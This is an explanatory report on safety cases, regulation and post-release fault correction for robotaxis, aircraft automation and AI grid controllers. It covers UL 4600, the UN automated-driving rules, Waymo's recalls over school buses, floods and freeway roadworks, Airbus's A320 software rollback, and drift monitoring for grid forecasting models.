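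NERC's white paper also covers tools like these, which control-room staff can trust too little or too much. Staff who distrust a good tool get no benefit from it, and those who trust it too much stop checking its advice. There is little evidence about which happens. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined operators' performance, mental workload and trust as they solved simulated grid problems with and without a prototype that recommended actions. The prototype was at an early stage, and a related pilot had only one participant. Such studies can improve a tool's design, but they can't show how a crew would treat the same tool after a year of good advice.

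Researchers at PNNL, another American laboratory, have run simulator training exercises with four utilities in which the trainer periodically asks operators questions to measure how well they understand the state of the grid. A trainer could add wrong recommendations to such an exercise and count how many the operators accept. If a tool gives bad advice once in 200 recommendations and an operator sees 20 per shift, the operator will see bad advice once every ten shifts on average. Ten planted mistakes in one day of training would give that operator as much practice at rejecting bad advice as 100 ordinary shifts.

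## The safety case and permission to operate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is meant to explain how the evidence fits together, because a company can have a hazard analysis, test results, a proof, millions of miles of records and trained supervisors without having shown that the system is acceptably safe. Some regulators want to see a safety case before they let a system operate. Others check compliance with a list of rules, and for some systems nobody checks anything in advance.

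The safety case grew partly out of disasters. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) cites the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988.

### A sketch for a driverless taxi

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The safety case also includes the assumptions the evidence depends on.

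Suppose a company wants to run 300 robotaxis in one city. Its main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk on mapped streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, when there is no snow. A much simplified case might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A. The car handles other people's mistakes at least as well as an attentive driver | Simulated conflicts, compared with a reference driver | Covers only conflicts that others start |
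| B. The car slows down where a child could step out unseen | Recorded speeds past schools and parked cars | The map shows every school |
| C. After a fault, the car stops somewhere safe | Faults introduced on purpose on a closed track | Engineers chose the faults |
| D. Remote staff answer requests within a minute | Logs from a trial service | No more than 15 requests arrive per minute |
| E. The company notices when any of this stops being true | Alarms tested with planted errors | Somebody acts on the alarms |

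In the argument, the company has to explain why these claims are enough together. Without claim B, for example, the case would have the gap that Koopman pointed out after the collision in Santa Monica. By writing down its assumptions, the company also learns what to monitor. In a power cut like San Francisco's, requests might rise to 25 a minute, and claim D would no longer hold even though the logs behind it were still accurate.

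Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent. A real case may contain hundreds of claims, so the case is much stronger if some claims back up others and a single false claim isn't enough to lead to an injury.

### UL 4600

The main American standard for such cases is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. Koopman, who led its development with the organisation, described it to Underwriters Laboratories as requirements and lessons learned that inform what goes into a safety case. The standard is 281 pages long and contains no driving test, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking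 Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition added self-driving lorries.

This approach leaves companies free to choose their technology, but it provides no pass mark. According to the standard's scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, the requirements are necessary "but possibly not sufficient" and the lists of things to consider are not exhaustive. A company could work through every item and still miss a hazard, such as a pedestrian carrying plywood.

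### How Waymo builds its case

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe how the company argues for the "absence of unreasonable risk". They divide hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from other events while the car is in service, such as an intruder getting in.

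Each test method has an acceptance criterion, and the case makes two claims about it, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. For behavioural hazards, Waymo also records what each criterion covers:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the robotaxi or somebody else starts the conflict
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
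- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
- whether it judges single events or averages

This makes gaps visible. The simulated tests against NIEON, the attentive reference driver, leave out conflicts that the robotaxi starts. They also cover only cars that are working normally and judge only the overall result, so other methods have to cover the rest.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies twelve readiness criteria before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a software update that affects safety. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision. Kusano and colleagues write that, for the simulated tests, a report describes how a new area differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new.

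Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the case itself. Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". Writing almost three years before the Santa Monica collision, they give a policy of limiting speed where something blocks the car's view as an example of a behavioural safeguard, but they don't say whether Waymo's cars followed such a policy. An outsider would need the case itself to find out whether it included anything like claim B, and on what evidence.

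### The search for confirming evidence

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, often after the design is finished. Favarò and colleagues accept this as a natural concern and concede that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

Evidence can support a claim only weakly. Suppose an assessor thinks a car is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If safe cars pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time and unsafe cars pass it 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises her confidence that the car is safe from 50 to only 52 per cent. If unsafe cars pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 91 per cent. An author looking for support could fill a safety case with tests that unsafe cars usually pass too. Formulas called confirmation measures can quantify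 this difference, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method it applies, don't say how high a score is enough.

One remedy is to make the people writing a safety case search for doubts as well as support. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting this search in the case, just as engineers keep a log of hazards. These doubts are called defeaters, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two types. Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi always stops for school buses. A video of the car driving past one is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false. If it turns out that every test used a parked bus in full sunlight, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true but the evidence no longer supports it. The people writing the case must answer each doubt,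 reduce the danger or openly accept the remaining risk.

Waymo adds two columns to its argument tables, one for limitations and one for alternatives it rejected. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another employee reviews it independently. These measures help, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the car.

Outside auditors can be more independent. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to EVMagz, the auditors compared the safety case programme with an industry consortium's best practice and an international standard for assurance arguments. Such an audit is good evidence that a company follows sound procedures, but weaker evidence that each claim about the car is true. *Assurance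 2.0* says that competent outside reviewers are a good defence against bias, but that they are usually involved only occasionally and mostly near the end.

Indicators that the company monitors after release can show that a claim was wrong. Suppose the company claims that its cars brake hard for a pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 miles, because they slow down early. It should then count about 10 such events at most in a million miles. If it counts 20, the claim is probably false, because a fleet that met the limit would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of reaching that number. The company learns this before anyone is hurt. It should decide in advance what count will trigger an investigation, or its staff may be tempted to explain away a high count.

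### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulations for automated driving systems. The two versions have largely the same technical content, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Members recognise one another's approvals. The other version, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. Each country decides how to bring that regulation into its own law.

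The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation No. 185, can't take effect before late January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

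These rules set four main requirements for manufacturers. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for handling safety from development until the vehicles are taken out of service. It must write a safety case and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and the authorities may ask for further tests. After release, it must monitor its vehicles and report incidents that affect safety. The vehicles also need a recorder for safety data. A late change, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation toolchain.

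The forum's session report, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. A fixed test works well for a seat belt, which faces much the same forces in every crash of a given kind. But a regulator can't list everything a driverless car will meet, and a developer who knew the 50 official scenarios could tune the software to pass them. Software updates may also change how the car drives after the test.

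The disadvantage is that regulators have to rely more on judgment. The rules require an automated system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, and they say its driving "shall not cause a collision". But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that the draft global regulation contained no objective, numerical performance requirements. Two authorities could therefore disagree about the same safety case, yet under the 1958 agreement an approval from the more lenient one would also count in the other's country. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance, still in draft that summer, meant to make authorities' decisions more consistent.

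The drafters still have many questions to settle. In May, experts discussed whether the term "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. In October, GlobalAutoRegs listed a European Commission proposal to require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan might have reduced the congestion when Waymo's cars queued for advice in San Francisco.

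### Self-certification and Tesla's Cybercab

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, so it would be hard to add a safety case to them. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. They note that no federal regulation specifically governs automated driving systems.

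The standards mostly assume a human driver. The one for car brakes, for example, has long required a foot control. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit query the day service began, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to see the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

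Tesla may have been right despite the query, because a rule about mirrors may have no purpose in a car without a driver. But if a manufacturer can decide for itself which rules are irrelevant, it also decides how much it has to prove. Manufacturers can instead ask NHTSA for an exemption, which the law normally limits to 2,500 vehicles a year. The UN forum dealt with the same problem by amending about 90 regulations to make clear how they apply to vehicles without driver controls.

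The federal standards set no requirement for how well the software drives, so even an undisputed certificate wouldn't show that the Cybercab brakes for pedestrians. States fill part of this gap. California's Public Utilities Commission admitted Waymo to four programmes between July 2019 and August 2023, starting with trials that had a driver on board, according to Waymo's *Passenger Safety Plan Update* (2024).

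In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. It had not become law when Sidley's lawyers wrote about it that spring. In September, NHTSA was still examining the Cybercab under the existing standards.

### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation, which depends on whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The government judges this against principles that aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A service with nobody on board in charge of the vehicle also needs a licensed operator.

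The Act makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or to withhold safety information. This gives executives a personal reason to disclose evidence against their own safety case, which a voluntary standard can't do. The government said in 2025 that it planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

China approves vehicles in stages. Under a national pilot programme that began in late 2023, carmakers apply together with the organisations that will use the cars, and the approval covers particular roads. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, one for up to 50 km/h in traffic jams and the other for up to 80 km/h. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the cities where they operate. China has been drafting mandatory national safety requirements for automated driving. Its pilot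 is stricter than American self-certification because an authority decides before the car goes into use, but a permit for a few roads provides little evidence about how the car would perform elsewhere.

### New functions in the air

Aviation regulators approve a design by issuing a type certificate. The regulator and the manufacturer agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer shows that the design complies with each one through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. If a design has a feature that the rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that model. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005) covered several features of Embraer's E190 family, including its electronic flight controls and a system that automatically controls engine thrust during take-off.

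The same process now applies to Embraer's Enhanced Takeoff System, which automates part of the take-off. A pilot normally raises the nose at a calculated speed, a step called rotation, and the aircraft leaves the ground. Embraer's system rotates the aircraft and controls the start of the climb automatically. The reports don't describe any learned component. A flight crew still supervises and can intervene, according to AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*.

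In 2021, Embraer applied to add an automated takeoff system to its E195-E2. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed special conditions on 27 October 2026 because its rules presume that a pilot rotates the aircraft, or raises its nose for takeoff. The required runway length would have to allow for variations in the speed at which the system rotates the aircraft, and the aircraft would have to stay within its limits after an engine failure. The system would also have to keep the aircraft safe to fly.

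If the system failed to raise the nose during takeoff and the pilot needed three seconds to take over, an aircraft moving at 150 knots (77 metres per second) would use about 230 more metres of runway. Embraer says the system can shorten the runway an aircraft needs, so regulators have to check that the shorter distance still leaves enough margin for such a failure.

The FAA's conditions were still a proposal at the end of October. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* reported that Brazil's regulator, which leads the certification, had expected to approve the system in September or October, with American and European authorities to follow.

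Merlin Labs' autonomous pilot is further from approval and does contain a learned component. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, working with the FAA, completed the third of four software reviews for two parts of the system. One is the computer that directs the flight path. The other, which contains the learned component, can turn air traffic control's spoken instructions into commands for heading, altitude and airspeed. The flight computer could therefore work perfectly and still direct the aircraft the wrong way if the learned component misinterpreted "heading 210" as "heading 310".

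Merlin also closed an issue paper on the machine learning. Applicants and regulators use issue papers to settle questions that existing rules don't answer. The company says it and the regulator have agreed on what evidence the regulator will need. Merlin still has to satisfy the regulator before it can get a certificate, but the agreement is progress because applicants don't yet have finished rules on learned components to follow.

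Checking rules one at a time can miss dangers that arise from how parts interact, as happened with Boeing's MCAS flight-control software. Anyone writing a safety case has to consider how the parts work together. But Boeing had already written down its assumptions about pilots, so a safety case would have helped only if somebody had challenged those assumptions.

### Who approves a grid controller

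No North American regulator approves an AI controller for the grid before a utility switches it on. NERC writes mandatory reliability standards, which federal regulators approve. They cover what grid companies must achieve, such as keeping power flows within limits and employing certified control-room operators. Auditors can check compliance, and violations can lead to fines. The company decides whether to use a neural network or a conventional program, and it remains responsible for the result.

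NERC's CIP cybersecurity standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They restrict who can access these computers and how companies can change them. Tom Alrich, who writes about the standards, points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that almost all of them predate generative AI and don't address it. He argues that a language model falls outside the rules if it only advises a person with authorised access, because the model does not itself affect the grid within 15 minutes.

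Relying on an operator to approve a model's advice leaves a gap if the operator says yes out of habit and carries out bad advice within seconds. A regulator could close this gap by checking how quickly operators usually accept the model's advice.

Alrich thinks that a language model should never control equipment that operates the grid, because nobody can fully audit the model or be sure that they have fixed a fault in it. He writes that the grid needs "100% certainty", but no controller provides that. Conventional programs fail too, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. His objection is stronger if it is about whether engineers can limit the harm a controller could cause. They may be able to do so for a small neural network with a run-time monitor, but it would be much harder for a language model that can issue any command.

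Power plants face something closer to prior approval. European connection rules require the owner of a new large plant to show through tests and simulations that the plant meets technical requirements, and the grid operator must then give final permission. These requirements concern how the plant behaves, so they apply whether or not its controller is learned. The check depends on accurate models, as the Texas solar plants showed.

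The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic or the supply of electricity. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Two features limit what the Act adds for grids. Providers of these systems assess their own compliance, so the arrangement resembles American self-certification more than type approval. It also isn't clear which grid controllers count as safety components. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, but an explanatory passage describes safety components of critical infrastructure as parts the infrastructure can function without. A learned program that detects dangerous overloads seems to fit both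 descriptions, while a learned dispatch program fits the first but perhaps not the second, even though it could do more damage.

The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own sector laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, which is one reason EASA's proposals cover human oversight and data. For cars, EU type approval can incorporate UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025), so Regulation No. 185 could become part of the approval process.

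Official advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, is more specific but not binding. In December 2025, American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners in several other countries published principles for using AI there. The agencies advise companies to decide first whether they need AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the equipment can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

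## Faults found after release

Before a machine enters service, regulators and companies judge it on tests of one version, in conditions the testers anticipated. Some faults appear only after release, and the company then has to fix them without causing new ones.

### From fault to fix

Companies correct faults after release in a repeating cycle. A company detects a fault through its own monitoring or from complaints, and its engineers work out the cause. Restricting use is usually the fastest protection. A robotaxi company can remove a type of road from its operational design domain within hours, while new software may take weeks. The engineers then change the software, test it again and release it, and the company monitors whether the fault comes back.

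A cautious company releases an update to a few cars first. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and the update contains a fault that appears on average once every 100,000 miles, releasing it to every car would produce about 20 incidents in the first week, compared with about one if only 5 per cent of the cars received it. But there is a 37 per cent chance that those few cars would have no incident that week, so a short trial can easily miss the fault.

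In the United States, a manufacturer must report a safety defect even if it has already fixed it, so a recall notice can follow the repair, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. In May 2025, Waymo recalled software that had sometimes failed to detect chains and gates, although it had updated all 1,212 cars by December 2024.

### How a fix can cause a new fault

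Retraining a neural network on school buses changes weights that it also uses for other vehicles, because the network doesn't store its response to school buses separately from its other responses.

The effect is easy to see in a model with only three weights. The model gives one point each for a large yellow vehicle, flashing red lights and being stopped in the lane, multiplies the points by the weights and adds the results. The car waits if the score is at least 0.5. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a stopped school bus scores 0.4, so the car wrongly drives on. Engineers correct this with one training step towards a score of 1. For an example x₁ with error e, the step changes the score of any other input x₂ by

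η × e × (x₁ · x₂),

where η is the step size and x₁ · x₂, in this model, is the number of features the two have in common. Here e is 0.6, and the engineers choose an η of 0.25. The bus shares all three features with itself, so its score rises by 0.45 to 0.85, and the car now waits. But a yellow lorry parked in the lane without flashing lights shares two of them. Its score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the car now waits behind a parked lorry as well.

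Regression testing is the main defence against faults introduced by an update. Engineers rerun the tests that the old version passed and look for any that the new one fails. The total score can hide new failures. If the old version passed 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,920, the update may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 30, and engineers have to examine those 30. Each fault found in service should also become a permanent test, preferably in many variations, because a network can learn to handle the bus in one recording and still fail with another bus.

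Retraining a model may change any of its outputs, so engineers have to repeat far more of their tests than they would after changing conventional software. Conventional software also needs regression tests, since a change in one part can expose a weakness in another, but a programmer can often trace which parts of the program use a changed line.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault of this kind. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Developers usually train prediction software on data, but Waymo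 didn't say whether the changed part was trained.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it later traced to the fault, which its own monitoring found, came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In another case that month, a robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Its *PE25013 Open Resume* said that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely already happened.

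Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over waiting for a bus.

The Austin school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 violations, five of them in November after software updates. Some of the cars in those five violations may not have had the correction yet, because the rollout had ended only three days before the letter. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software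 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By the company's count, the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another violation on 19 December, which brought the number recorded by Austin's bus cameras to at least 22. Children were visible in seven of the videos. Waymo said its performance had improved materially and that it was collecting data with the district on the buses' light patterns.

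At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even if the November correction had worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this, because the car was acting on the worker's answer.

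On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that, according to the agency, "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times.

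Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, which shows that the fix didn't end the problem, though it may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since has been much longer, with more cars on the road. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 25 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen by three-quarters. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because the total is hidden in NHTSA's public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

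Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it and somebody follows up. The number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses would be better evidence.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. The fault was in how the car responded to the water, not in its sensors or perception software.

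Waymo restricted its service the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes weather-related controls and map changes that keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely. Waymo filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles on 6 May. It was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

This interim remedy makes cars less likely to encounter a flooded lane but does not change how they respond to one. It relies on predicting where water will collect, so a car could still encounter a flooded lane if a water main burst on a dry day.

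### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025, knowing that roadworks could be a problem there. One of its software directors said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs that month and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered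 freeway construction zones*).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also put a sensible aim, keeping out of the way, above a more important one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June, four days before every car had it.

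The fault came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

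California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, which includes showing that its cars drive safely around emergency vehicles, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that it may still test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers, which would let it gather evidence without relying on the software alone.

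On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes. It covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The permanent remedy was still unfinished. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

### An officer hidden from view

The other recall Waymo filed that day followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

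A human driver would normally keep waiting, because an instruction to stop still applies when the officer who gave it is out of sight. Software needs an explicit way to store the instruction and a rule for when to clear it. Without that rule, the car will wait indefinitely after the officer leaves. One option is for the car to wait until that officer or another one signals it to go, and to contact remote staff if no officer has appeared after a minute.

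Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies. The last repair came nearly six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

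### What the tests missed

Any list of hazards for a car driving in a city would include school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers. Waymo had designed for at least some of them. The tests seem to have missed particular ways these ordinary situations can unfold.

Tests can miss timing faults. In the school-bus fault, the car often slowed or stopped correctly and then set off too early. A simulation that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. The case of the officer's signal was similar, because the car's first response was right. Tests of whether a car waits long enough need to continue until the reason for waiting has gone, and to include interruptions such as a lorry blocking the view for three or ten seconds.

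Tests can also miss a fault because it appears rarely. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 3,000 a week in the autumn of 2025, the 12 citations over about seven weeks amount to one per 1,750 encounters. Many violations probably led to no citation, so the true rate may have been several times higher. Even at one violation in 500 encounters, a set of 100 school-bus scenarios would have had an 82 per cent chance of revealing no violation. By the zero-failure rule, engineers would need about 1,500 varied scenarios to be 95 per cent confident of finding the fault, and would have to run them again for each release that might affect it.

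Cars in the same fleet also repeat each other's mistakes. Five cars made the same error in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area a month later. Thirteen incidents happened on just three days, so engineers have fewer than thirteen distinct examples to learn from. But if the first car to enter a closed lane triggers an alert, the company can close that road to the rest of the fleet within minutes.

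### Airbus goes back a version

Airbus dealt differently with a fault in its A320 family. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, the elevator aileron computer, when it ran a recent software version. That software is conventional and has no learned component.

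Airbus told airlines on 28 November that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed a fix. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Apart from a short grace period, airlines had to fix each aircraft before it carried passengers again. On most aircraft, engineers reinstalled the previous software version, which took two or three hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

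Returning to an earlier version is quick because the old software already has its approval and a service record, but it works only if that version doesn't have the fault. Waymo could in principle have stopped the school-bus violations by returning to the software it used before August 2025, though it would have lost every other improvement made since. It could not do the same for the fault involving closed lanes, because the June recall covered software dating back to March 2022, long before the cars carried passengers on freeways.

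Airbus took 29 days to get from the incident to the order, but after that no affected aircraft could carry passengers until it was repaired. Waymo's cars, by contrast, kept driving near Austin's schools while the company prepared and installed its correction. A pitch-down at low altitude could kill everyone on board, which justifies a stricter response to a single event. But cancelling flights worldwide costs far more than keeping robotaxis away from schools for an hour or two a day.

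### When a grid model drifts

A forecasting model can become inaccurate without anyone changing it. In the spring of 2020, lockdowns closed offices and factories, and forecasts based on earlier years overestimated demand on many grids. Engineers call this loss of accuracy drift, whether it is gradual or sudden.

Grid operators have an advantage over robotaxi companies here, because they soon learn what the right answer was. Tomorrow evening's demand is a measured fact by tomorrow night. They can therefore track the error e, which is actual demand minus forecast demand, and add up any persistent bias:

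S = max(0, previous S + e − k)

S returns to zero when the forecast errs in both directions, but grows when the forecast is too low day after day. The allowance k keeps small, ordinary errors from increasing S. A second sum with the signs reversed catches forecasts that are too high.

A forecast of a city's evening peak might typically be wrong by about 5 megawatts in either direction. If a new data centre then adds 8 megawatts, an error of that size on one evening wouldn't surprise anyone. But with k at 4, S grows by about 4 a day, so an alarm set at 20 will usually sound within a week. A heatwave can also cause a run of errors in one direction, so someone has to find out whether the change is likely to last.

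Operators can also check the inputs before the errors appear. If this week's temperatures or solar output are outside the range in the training data, the forecast is less trustworthy. When several models contribute to a forecast, as in Texas, a model diverging from the rest is another warning sign.

A grid operator that no longer trusts a demand-forecasting model can go back to the previous version, but this doesn't help if conditions have changed since that version was trained. A simpler forecast may then be better, such as last week's demand adjusted for temperature, or a human forecaster's estimate. The control room can also keep more generation in reserve until the errors shrink. The model is usually then retrained on recent data, and it needs regression tests as much as a car's updated software does. A model retrained on two mild winters may predict ordinary days better but underestimate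 demand in a severe freeze, so the tests should include the worst days on record.

Drift is harder to detect in a model that recommends actions. If it suggests switching a line and the operator agrees, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can replay past situations in a simulator and compare the advice with the alternatives. They can also count how often operators reject it, although a falling rejection rate could mean that the advice has improved or that operators have stopped checking it. As a fallback, staff can switch the model off and rely on conventional security analysis and written procedures, but this works only if they still practise using them.
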